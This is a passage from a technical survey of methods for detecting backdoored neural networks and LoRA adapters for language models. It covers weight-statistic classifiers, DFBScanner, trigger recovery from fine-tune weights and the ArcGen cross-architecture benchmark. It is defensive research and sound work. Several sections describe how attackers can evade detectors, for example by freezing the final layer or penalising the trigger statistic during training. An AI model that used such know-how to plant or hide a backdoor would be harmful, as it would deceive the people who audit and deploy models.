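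BPROM detects all-to-all backdoors poorly, whereas MNTD detected them in its original tests. BPROM's AUC also fell to 0.61 on CIFAR-10 when a blending attack poisoned only 5% of the training data. It tunes the border for each suspect model by trial and error, which presumably takes far more than ten queries. Huang and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD on CIFAR-10, but these are so close to the original results that they are probably not new measurements.

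Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, keep the pool of clean and trojaned models but replace the meta-classifier with a distance measure. They target semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a natural feature such as racing stripes on a car. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority pays a company to train a model and then checks the result. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the authority's clean models. The trojaned models only help set the threshold, which maximises the share of trojaned models caught plus the share of clean models passed.

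This is close to the one-class variant of MNTD but adds trojaned examples. It needs fewer than 30 models and often separates clean from trojaned ones completely. However, the authority has to know the full training data, the architecture and the training procedure, so the method does not suit someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model.

Other recent detectors still train on labelled models but use no queries. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights used to customise large language models. Its classifier uses 20 numbers computed from each adapter's weights, and it correctly labelled every unseen test adapter in three model families. *Z-PEFT* (2026) also uses adapter weights, and trains one detector on a mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter types. The detector separates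 clean from trojaned adapters almost perfectly when they come from sources it was trained on, and somewhat less well when they come from other sources.

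## Classifiers that read a model's weights

A detector with white-box access can read a model's weights, which requires no test images and no guess about the trigger. A classifier can take each network's weights as one long list, but lists from different architectures differ in length, and the same position in two lists holds weights with different functions. For example, ResNet18 has about 11 million weights and DenseNet-121 has about 8 million.

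Even within one architecture, the arbitrary numbering of neurons affects the list. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂)
- output = 5h₁ − 4h₂

Suppose a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has the weights (2, 1, −1, 3, 5, −4). Swapping the hidden neurons changes the list to (−1, 3, 2, 1, −4, 5), but the output stays the same for every input. A classifier that relies on the first weight would receive 2 in one case and −1 in the other. The neurons in a layer of 64 can be ordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

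### Summary statistics for each layer

Statistics that ignore the order of the weights avoid this problem. Reese and colleagues describe a detector of this kind from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the teams in TrojAI. It computes statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of the weights in each layer or channel. A random forest or a gradient boosting model, both of which combine many decision trees, then uses these statistics to classify the network.

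The detector can also use singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions. The first layer of the small network above has singular values of about 3.19 and 2.19, and reordering its neurons doesn't change them. A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional array, which the detector must flatten into a matrix. Different ways of flattening the array give different singular values, so the detector must flatten every model's weights the same way.

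ICSI's detector reached an AUC of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven TrojAI rounds, which covered malware detection, reinforcement learning and text. It scored 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 in another malware round. Checking all the models in a round usually took less than an hour, but object detection took about 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many layers.

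It is less clear why such statistics work. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned networks have larger weights, as one might expect because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. The test used ResNets from TrojAI's Round 11 and measured the size of their weights by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. A random forest given each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms do carry some information, but in their pattern across layers rather than in the overall size of the weights.

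Summary statistics give every layer the same number of features, whatever its width, but a deeper network still produces a longer list. The tenth layer of a ResNet also has no exact counterpart in a VGG.

### Linear classification of selected weights

Huster and colleagues use the weights themselves and train a separate classifier for each architecture. Two models count as having the same architecture if their layers have the same types, connections and sizes. (If only the last layer differs, because the models have different numbers of labels, the detector leaves that layer out.) The method treats each array of weights, or tensor, as a unit:

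1. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries and, where possible, subtract the weights of a reference model. This is usually the public pretrained network that all the models started from.
2. Train a logistic regression on each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate held-out clean and trojaned models.
3. Within those tensors, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
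4. Fit a final logistic regression to the 1,000 weights.

If T is the list of selected weights, the probability that the model is trojaned is

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·T + b)))

where w and b are the coefficients learned in the last step. A linear rule of this kind can use a weight only if it tends to be higher, or lower, in trojaned models, which is why the third step looks for weights with that property.

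The selection could easily pick weights that separate clean from trojaned models only by chance. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned training models, a useless weight has roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2, so a few thousand of every ten million useless weights would look informative. First testing whole tensors on held-out models reduces this risk, but the method still needed about 50 training models per architecture to work well.

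Huster and colleagues used one configuration for every task and reached AUCs between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of the six TrojAI rounds they entered. Their AUC was 0.52 in the other, Round 13, where the test models had different triggers and a different distribution from the training models. ICSI's statistics did better in that round, with an AUC of 0.75.

### Sorting the weights, and when it helps

Huster and colleagues deal with arbitrary numbering by sorting the entries of each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the small network then have the same first layer, (−1, 1, 2, 3), and the same output weights, (−4, 5). But sorting also makes some different networks indistinguishable. A network with the output −4h₁ + 5h₂ has the same sorted weights but computes a different function.

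The table compares AUCs with and without sorting. The first four groups come from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 academic competition, and the other three from TrojAI's Round 11.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five-layer convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
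| GTSRB, vision transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The contrast probably arises because fine-tuning changes a pretrained network only moderately. If two models start from the same network, neuron 17 of a given layer probably still responds to similar things in both. A weight in a given position then has much the same role in every model, and a backdoor may shift it in a consistent direction. Sorting the weights destroys this information, because in a tensor with a million entries, a slightly raised weight moves past some of its neighbours and the sorted list barely changes.

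When each model starts from its own random weights, neuron 17 in one model does not correspond to neuron 17 in another. The neurons' positions are mostly noise, so discarding them makes the models easier to compare.

This explanation does not cover every result. TrojAI's reinforcement learning models also started from random weights, yet the unsorted detector scored 1.00 and 0.89 on them, no worse than the sorted one. Unsorted weights were also enough for CIFAR-100. This may be because some positions are not arbitrary. For example, the output labels have a fixed order, so each label's bias can be compared across models.

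It is also uncertain how much sorting pretrained models hurts detection. On the competition's own test set for Round 11, the detector scored 0.99 with or without sorting. The much lower ResNet figure in the table must come from a different set of test models. The evidence is clearer for Round 15, on question answering, where sorting lowered the competition score from 0.97 to 0.81.

Sorting also helped with new triggers when the models started from random weights. Huster and colleagues trained detectors on Fashion-MNIST models (small pictures of clothes) with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested them on models with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. None of these experiments tested a new architecture, because a classifier fitted to 1,000 particular positions in one network cannot be applied to a network with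 a different architecture.

### Detectors that ignore the order of neurons and layers

SRI International, another TrojAI team, built detectors that are themselves neural networks and whose structure guarantees the same answer for every numbering. Reese and colleagues explain the design with a Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of constant, linear, quadratic and higher terms. A general function of three inputs has 13 coefficients up to the quadratic terms. If its value must not depend on the order of the inputs, only four remain:

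f(x) = a + b·Σxᵢ + c·Σxᵢ² + d·(Σxᵢ)²

The same four are enough for any number of inputs. Sums over neurons are therefore the natural building blocks, and SRI's networks alternate them with ordinary learned layers. A weight matrix needs sums over both rows and columns, because the neurons on either side can be reordered.

SRI tested two versions. One reads a 100-bin histogram of each layer's weights and eigenvalues. The other reads the raw weight matrices, which takes so much memory that a 24-gigabyte graphics card cannot handle ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights. SRI therefore tried this version only on small networks that detect malware in PDF files.

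| TrojAI round | Histograms | Raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing, January 2022 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | not tested |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 0.98 | not tested |

Both versions also ignore the order of the layers. SRI wanted the detectors to work on unseen architectures, and reasoned that a trojan in one part of a network often makes the whole network behave as trojaned. A set of layers can have any size, so the same detector can accept a network with 10 layers or 100.

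Ignoring layer order is a much stronger assumption than ignoring neuron order, because swapping two layers usually changes the function. SRI's detectors rarely led the competition, possibly for two reasons the team suggests: the assumption about layers may not hold, and the histograms may be too coarse to capture the signs of a trojan. The improvement from 0.67 to 0.80 with raw weights supports the second reason. So do the results of Round 11 (September 2022), where the linear classifier with access to individual weights scored 0.99 and the histograms scored 0.68.

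The published AUCs do not separate seen from unseen architectures. The lower accuracy is therefore well documented, but the hoped-for benefit is not.

SRI got better results when it replaced the weights with their gradients on triggered inputs, which measure how the network's loss responds to small changes in each weight. This raised the AUC to 0.90 on image classification and 0.91 on PDF malware, but the method scored only 0.51 in a later object detection round. Unlike a detector that reads only weights, it also needs inputs that activate the backdoor.

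### Larger models are harder to check

In an experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, ICSI found that detection was less accurate for larger models. The suggested explanation is that many tiny weight changes in a large network can add up to a strong response to the trigger, while a small network needs larger changes that are easier to detect. The same reasoning applies to a large network trained on an easy task, because much of its capacity is unused.

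Reese and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this result. A larger model gives the detector more features, so it needs more training models to avoid overfitting. If the number of training models is fixed, the detector would do worse on larger models even if their backdoors were no better hidden. The models also differed in design, and a backdoor may be easier to find in a ResNet than in a VGG of similar size. A cleaner test would widen a single architecture step by step and give the detector the same number of features at every width.

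TrojAI's Round 9, on language tasks, shows how much the number of training models matters. Huster and colleagues had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of their classifiers did poorly. After they added the test models the organisers had released, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector still did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa, which fits the idea of spare capacity. Huster and colleagues suggest that defenders could therefore choose models no larger than their task requires.

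### Weight-based detectors of 2026

Reading only the final layer avoids the numbering problem, because each label there has its own set of weights and the labels have a fixed order. A backdoored model has to assign triggered images of every class to the target label, so that label's weights tend to have an unusually large sum. In TrojAI, a team from the University of California San Diego added up the weights for each label and applied a standard test for a single outlier.

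Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that this sign is unreliable. The score for label i is

zᵢ = wᵢ·f(x) + bᵢ

where f(x) contains the features from the rest of the network, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the label's weights and bias. Training can raise the target's score on triggered images through larger weights, through a larger bias or by adjusting a few weights that respond to the trigger. Which of these happens varies with the architecture and the attack. On their benchmark, the outlier test caught 64% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones.

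The detector DFBScanner uses up to 62 indicators for each label, based on measures such as the mean, variance and norm of its weights, its bias, and how similar its weights are to those of other labels. It averages the indicators into one score per label and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. It flags the model if the cosine similarity between the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, falls below a threshold.

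DFBScanner caught 97.2% of 1,200 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 1.0% of 210 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. On a larger set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, it caught the same share but wrongly flagged 4.2%. The models covered 12 architectures, and the detection rate varied among them. On CIFAR-10, it caught every trojaned ResNet18 but only 80% of the VGG16s and 66% of the models with a six-layer convolutional design. Yu and colleagues attribute the misses to the several fully connected layers at the end of these two designs, which spread out the signs of the backdoor.

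Yu and colleagues did not test DFBScanner on an unseen architecture. They chose its indicators, threshold and clean average using another 1,024 models with the same architectures and datasets as the test models. They also showed that the detector can work without this calibration set by flagging the models that differ from the rest of a mostly clean collection. In those tests it missed at most one trojaned model per dataset. But the collections contained between 11 and 25 clean networks of each architecture, so this approach would not help someone with a single model of an unfamiliar design.

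An attacker can also avoid changing the final layer. When Yu and colleagues trained backdoors into networks whose final layer came from a clean model and stayed fixed, DFBScanner caught 12% of them on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. Keeping that layer fixed lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2 to 3.

Other recent work concerns LoRA adapters, which store only the changes to a base model and so resemble a model from which the reference has already been subtracted. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got their perfect results from three separate detectors, one each for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each trained on 500 labelled adapters. The most informative type of feature was different in all three. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call the signal "not architecture-invariant" and note that a new model family needs its own labelled set. They did not test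 a detector on a family it had not been trained on.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether a weight statistic carries over to other models. The statistic measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies between parts of the network. It separated clean from trojaned adapters perfectly on Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC was only 0.65 on the 7-billion version and 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B. Related statistics reached an AUC of 1.00 on Llama, though with only six adapters this could easily be luck. None exceeded 0.70 on the larger Qwen.

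The drop within the Qwen family fits ICSI's finding about size, but some of the larger model's adapters had weak backdoors. Those trained on five poisoned examples, for instance, had an attack success rate of 58%. Lelle also found that the threshold could fail to transfer even when the AUC did. The statistic still had an AUC of 1.00 when the adapters' rank, which sets their capacity, changed from 16 to 8 or 32. But the threshold chosen at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

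Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids the need for trojaned training examples and tries to recover part of the trigger itself. For every token k in a language model's vocabulary, the method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ and z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and a trusted reference, and x(k) is the internal vector that represents token k at that layer of the base model. A large σ(k) means fine-tuning strongly changed the layer's response to the token. Some tokens score highly in almost any fine-tuned version of the same model, so the method computes z by subtracting the average for clean versions, μ(k), from σ(k) and dividing by their standard deviation, s(k). It reports the word-like token with the highest z in the early layers.

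That token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Khilar had fixed the procedure in advance and developed it mostly on SmolLM2, so the six GPT-2 results are nearly a test on an unseen architecture, although some earlier GPT-2 experiments had influenced the design. All the models were small, and an attacker who knew the formula could defeat the method without weakening the backdoor by penalising σ for the trigger during training.

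Only the procedure carried over to GPT-2. The averages and standard deviations had to be computed again from clean fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and Khilar recommends at least five, plus a reference, for each new base model. This is far fewer than the 500 labelled adapters per family in the work on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but the defender must still know the base model and have clean examples derived from it.

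## Why detection fails on unseen architectures, and attempts to repair it

A detector can rank models correctly within every architecture and still fail on a mixture of architectures. Suppose it gives clean ResNets a score of 0.2 and trojaned ones 0.4, while clean MobileNets (compact image classifiers designed for phones) score 0.5 and trojaned ones 0.7. Within each architecture, the trojaned models score higher, so the AUC is 1. But if the four kinds of model are pooled in equal numbers, the AUC falls to 0.75, because a quarter of the possible pairings of a trojaned model with a clean one match a trojaned ResNet with a clean MobileNet, and the detector gives the clean model the higher score in all of these.

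A detection threshold that works for one architecture can also fail on another. A threshold of 0.3 classifies every ResNet correctly but flags every MobileNet, clean or trojaned. Raising it to 0.6 classifies every MobileNet correctly but misses every trojaned ResNet.

Medical risk scores raise the same issue, with groups of patients in place of architectures. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) introduced the cross-group AUC, the chance that a positive case from one group scores above a negative case from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives a formula that splits the pooled AUC into within-group and cross-group parts. For ResNets (R) and MobileNets (M), it is

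pooled AUC = p·q·A(R, R) + (1 − p)·(1 − q)·A(M, M) + p·(1 − q)·A(R, M) + (1 − p)·q·A(M, R)

Here p is the share of trojaned models that are ResNets, q is the share of clean models that are ResNets, and A(R, M) is the chance that a trojaned ResNet scores above a clean MobileNet. In the example, p and q are both ½, A(R, M) is 0 and the other three A values are 1, which gives 0.75.

Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is. If 90% of the trojaned models but only 10% of the clean ones are ResNets, a detector that gives every ResNet a 1 and every MobileNet a 0 has a pooled AUC of 0.90, although it uses only the architecture to score each model. Calculating the AUC separately for each architecture would reveal the problem, since both values would be 0.5. But separate AUCs can also mislead, as *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020)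 points out, because they leave out comparisons between groups. A test of transfer should therefore report both pooled and separate AUCs.

The opening example is a mild form of the problem because subtracting 0.3 from every MobileNet's score solves it completely. A defender could estimate that correction from a few clean MobileNets. But if the detector cannot correctly rank the models within a new architecture, this kind of correction doesn't help, because adding a constant leaves their order unchanged.

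### The ArcGen benchmark

Yang and colleagues ran the most extensive test of transfer between architectures, as part of their work on the detector ArcGen. Their 16,896 models cover MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten classes of ImageNet. On the first three datasets they used six architectures:

- a simple convolutional network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and four for the others
- ResNet18
- SENet18, which adds to a ResNet a mechanism for strengthening or weakening whole channels
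- MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, three compact designs

The defender trains shadow models of the first three architectures, with 256 clean and 256 trojaned models of each, and never sees the compact designs. The triggers for the shadow models come from MNTD's random recipe. The suspect models have either patch triggers, as in BadNets, or blended ones. Both types resemble triggers in the shadow models, so the main experiments test transfer to new architectures much more than transfer to new attacks. (Three further attacks, SIG, WaNet and BppAttack, were absent from training.)

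The attacker receives a random 55% of the training images and the defender receives the other 45%, far more than the 2% the defender had in MNTD's original experiments. With this much data, the defender's shadow models are about as accurate as the suspect models on GTSRB (95.5% and 95.2% for clean models), which removes one possible cause of poor transfer.

For ImageNet, the defender trains 64 clean and 64 trojaned models for each of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. The unseen architectures are SENet18, ShuffleNetV2 and three sizes of vision transformer.

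### Existing detectors on new architectures

The table gives AUCs on GTSRB models with patch triggers. MNTD and litmus patterns used the same shadow models. The last column is for Maximum-Margin-based Backdoor Detection (MM-BD), which needs no shadow models.

| Suspect architecture | In the training set? | MNTD | Litmus patterns | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
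| SENet18 | yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | no | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

MNTD worked well on the architectures in its training set but performed close to chance on the others. A shift in scores like the one in the opening example cannot explain the drop, because these AUCs compare models of the same architecture.

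An AUC of 0.32 means that a random trojaned EfficientNetB0 scored higher than a random clean one only 32% of the time, so the detector tended to rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to 0.68, so the networks' answers contain some information about the backdoor. But a defender would need labelled EfficientNets to know to reverse the scores. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the wrong order, because litmus patterns also had AUCs of 0.31 on EfficientNets with blended triggers, and 0.29 on the patch triggers when the training set contained only the simple network and SENet18.

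A reversal can occur whenever a backdoor has opposite effects on the same measurement in two architectures. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments with unlearnable data, for instance, most types of altered data made loops more persistent in ResNet-18 but less persistent in DenseNet-121.

MM-BD searches for the input that most strongly favours each class. For class c, it computes the maximum margin

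max over x of [ℓ_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of ℓ_k(x)]

where ℓ_c(x) is the logit for class c on input x. An unusually large margin for one class suggests that the class is a backdoor's target. No architecture is seen or unseen for MM-BD, yet its AUC still ranged from 0.49 to 0.96 on GTSRB. On ImageNet it reached 0.94 on SENet18 but only 0.47 to 0.53 on the three vision transformers.

Backdoors may therefore be harder to detect in some architectures than in others, even without a transfer problem. A fair measure of transfer compares a detector's performance on the same architecture when that architecture is in the training set and when it is not. Yang and colleagues repeated the GTSRB experiment with eight different training sets, which allows this comparison for four architectures. MNTD's AUC on MobileNetV2 was between 0.80 and 0.88 when MobileNetV2 was in the training set, and 0.55 or 0.57 when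 it was not. Most of the drop on MobileNetV2 is therefore a failure of transfer.

The same comparison is impossible for EfficientNetB0 on GTSRB because none of the eight training sets included it. The ImageNet training set did include it, and there MNTD detected patch triggers in it with an AUC of 0.88. Backdoors in EfficientNets can evidently be detected, although this result comes from a different task.

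Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in the models' outputs. They used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close, to plot the features extracted by MNTD and litmus patterns. The features formed separate groups for different architectures. The researchers also cite differences in test accuracy, such as 92% for the simple network and 97% for ResNet18 on GTSRB.

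The plots are good evidence that outputs depend on architecture, but accuracy is a crude proxy, since two equally accurate networks can produce very different outputs for the same artificial query. Separate groups alone also don't explain AUCs near 0.5, because a uniform shift would move the clean and trojaned models together and leave their order unchanged. The new architecture must also change how a backdoor affects the outputs, or move them into a region where that effect no longer changes the meta-classifier's score.

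Detection does not always fail on unseen architectures, though. On the ImageNet models with patch triggers, MNTD's average AUC was 0.83 for seen architectures and 0.76 for unseen ones. With blended triggers, it was slightly higher on unseen architectures (0.78) than on seen ones (0.75), and MNTD scored 0.92 on one of the vision transformers. These figures are closer to MNTD's original AUCs of 0.81 to 0.90 on unseen dog-and-cat classifiers, which also came from ImageNet. The near-guessing results on GTSRB therefore should not be treated as typical of learned detectors.

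### How ArcGen aligns features

Like MNTD, ArcGen starts with optimised queries, but it processes the model's outputs before they reach the classifier. This is meant to keep information about the backdoor and remove information about the architecture.

The opening example shows how this could work. Suppose each score is the sum of two measurements, x and y. All ResNets have x = 0.2 and all MobileNets have x = 0.5, while y is 0 for clean models and 0.2 for trojaned ones. These sums match the scores in the example. A detector that used only y would have a pooled AUC of 1, and a threshold of 0.1 would work for both architectures.

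In practice the two kinds of information are mixed together in hundreds of outputs, so ArcGen has to learn to separate them. It feeds a network's outputs p through two fully connected alignment layers A, which produce the features e = A(p). The first layer expands the list of outputs to four times its length, and the second shrinks it back. With ten queries and 43 labels, for example, the layers would have 430 inputs and about 1.5 million weights, so they need some constraint on what they learn.

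A small classifier g then predicts from e whether the network is trojaned. The first loss, L_t, is the classification error that MNTD minimises, averaged over the N shadow models.

#### The architecture discriminator

A second classifier D, the discriminator, tries to predict the architecture aₙ of each shadow model from the same features eₙ. Its loss is the cross-entropy

L_ad = (1/N)·Σₙ ℓ_ad(D(eₙ), aₙ)

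The discriminator's weights are adjusted to minimise L_ad, whereas the queries and alignment layers are adjusted to minimise

L_t + λ·L_dla, where L_dla = −L_ad

Minimizing L_dla increases the discriminator's error, so the queries and alignment layers learn features that g can use to detect a backdoor but D cannot use to identify the architecture. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1.

With three equally common architectures, a discriminator that can only guess has a cross-entropy of ln 3 (about 1.10), and a perfect one has 0. If a well-trained discriminator stays near 1.10, the features give it little usable information about architecture.

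A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts train in a single pass. It sits between the alignment layers and the discriminator, passing features forward unchanged but reversing the sign of the training signal that comes back. The discriminator therefore learns to recognise the architecture from the features, while everything before the reversal layer learns to produce features that make this harder.

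#### Matching models with the same attack

Another loss uses the fact that the defender controls the attacks on the shadow models. For each attack setting, such as a particular trigger with target label 7, the defender trains a network of every seen architecture. If Tᵢ is a set of nᵢ models with the same attack, the loss is

L_sla = Σᵢ (1/(nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)))·Σ_{k≠l} d(e_k, e_l)

where the inner sum covers all pairs of models in Tᵢ. The distance d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of features point in the same direction. Minimising L_sla makes a trojaned ResNet and a trojaned SENet with the same attack look alike to the classifier. ArcGen applies this loss every five passes through the shadow models.

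#### Random masking of weights

Finally, ArcGen sets randomly chosen weights of the shadow models to zero during training:

θ' = θ ⊙ mask

Each entry of the mask is 0 or 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Yang and colleagues call this architecture randomisation. It resembles the dropout used for litmus patterns and has the same limitation.

### Results

The table compares MNTD and ArcGen on the three unseen architectures, with MNTD's AUC first.

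| Suspect models | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, patch | 0.57 / 0.94 | 0.52 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
| GTSRB, blended | 0.55 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| MNIST, patch | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.79 |
| MNIST, blended | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 0.44 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 0.56 / 0.88 |

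The average over all 18 comparisons rises from 0.61 for MNTD to 0.84 for ArcGen. ArcGen does at least as well as MNTD in every comparison, and the largest gain is 42.5 points, for MobileNetV2 with blended triggers on GTSRB. It does worst on EfficientNetB0 with GTSRB, where it is still a poor detector.

The pooled AUC was sometimes noticeably lower than the separate ones. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, ArcGen's AUC averaged 0.88 when computed separately for each of the six architectures, but was 0.80 when computed for all of them together. Its scores evidently still depended somewhat on the architecture, so a single threshold would cause more errors than the separate AUCs suggest.

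On ImageNet, ArcGen's training set contained only convolutional networks, yet it scored 0.80 to 0.88 on vision transformers with patch triggers and 0.89 to 0.96 on those with blended triggers. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is the widest between architectures in the benchmark. MNTD scored 0.73 to 0.79 on the same transformers with patch triggers and 0.85 to 0.92 with blended triggers, so ArcGen's advantage was much smaller than on GTSRB.

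In another experiment, the shadow models classified ten ImageNet classes and the suspect models classified ten different ones. This made almost no difference to ArcGen on seen architectures, where its average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.89 for patch triggers and stayed at 0.88 for blended ones. On unseen architectures, its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.78 for patch triggers and from 0.88 to 0.76 for blended ones. New classes were therefore a problem only when the architecture was also new, so tests that change one condition at a time may overestimate how well a detector works in practice.

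### Alignment or simply more architectures?

A detector trained on several architectures might transfer better without any special losses, because it cannot rely on the peculiarities of a single architecture. ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 are useful for testing this because none of the eight GTSRB training sets included them. The table gives average AUCs on both.

| Architectures in the training set | Training sets tested | MNTD | ArcGen |
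|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

Adding a third architecture raised both detectors' averages by 5 or 6 points, though part of that gain may come from the additional shadow models. Adding a fourth made almost no difference. With the same training set, ArcGen's average was 17 to 19 points higher than MNTD's. On this evidence, alignment raises the average about three times as much as adding a third architecture does.

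Yang and colleagues also removed parts of ArcGen one at a time. The averages below are for GTSRB models with patch triggers.

| Version | Three seen architectures | Three unseen architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Without the loss for matched attacks | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Without the discriminator's loss | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Without either loss | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Without weight masking | 0.97 | 0.78 |
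| Without alignment layers | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MNTD, for comparison | 0.91 | 0.53 |

Without the two alignment losses, ArcGen does no better than MNTD, so the extra layers and weight masking achieve little by themselves. Either loss alone restores most of the benefit, presumably because both make the features of different architectures more similar.

Without alignment layers, the discriminator works directly on the models' raw outputs, and training fails to converge. Yang and colleagues conclude that these layers are crucial. The layers seem to be necessary for the alignment losses to work, but detection on seen architectures is possible without them, since MNTD has none and reaches 0.91 there.

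The ablation also does not show whether matching the attacks across architectures matters. Removing the loss that uses the matched attacks changes little, but the shadow models presumably remain matched, so every architecture still has the same mix of triggers and target labels. If one architecture's shadow models had different attacks, or were mostly trojaned, information about the backdoor would help the discriminator identify the architecture, and ArcGen might learn to remove that information too. Defenders who collect trojaned models from different sources would face this problem, but they could avoid it by training all the shadow models themselves.

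### Which architectures the training set contains

ArcGen's performance depended heavily on which architectures it was trained on. The table lists the eight GTSRB training sets, ordered by AUC on EfficientNetB0.

| Training architectures | EfficientNetB0 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, SENet18 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Simple, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Simple, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
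| Simple, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Simple, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Simple, MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The two training sets without MobileNetV2 gave the worst results on both unseen architectures. EfficientNetB0 consists mainly of the type of block introduced in MobileNetV2, combined with the channel weighting of SENet. The best training set contained both MobileNetV2 and SENet. ShuffleNetV2, like MobileNetV2, saves computation by filtering each channel separately.

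This suggests that ArcGen transfers best to architectures built from parts it saw in training. The discriminator penalises only differences among the training architectures, so a new one may differ in ways that the alignment layers never learned to ignore. Yang and colleagues leave the cause to future work, and eight training sets are too few to determine it.

Adding the simple network to the shadow architectures lowered the AUC on EfficientNetB0, from 0.83 to 0.76 when the others were ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, and from 0.90 to 0.73 when they were SENet18, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2. MNTD's AUC also fell in both cases. One possible reason is that a very small network shares few signs of a backdoor with larger ones, so a detector that has to work on all of them can't rely on some signs that would have transferred. Whatever the reason, defenders should probably choose shadow architectures that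 resemble the models they expect to inspect, rather than add as many as possible.

The main benchmark used one of the less favourable training sets, so ArcGen can score higher than 0.62 on EfficientNetB0. But the low score is still realistic, because someone with only black-box access may not know which architecture to prepare for.

### Limits of the evidence

ArcGen needs many shadow models. Training the 1,536 models for one dataset took 48 hours on eight graphics cards, at an average of 15 minutes per model. Training the detector took another 3.5 hours, compared with about half an hour for MNTD. The same detector can then check any number of architectures, as long as the models have the same number of labels.

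The benchmark covers only image classification tasks with at most 43 labels, and its ImageNet models have only ten classes. It includes no language models and no suppliers' models trained with procedures the researchers did not choose.

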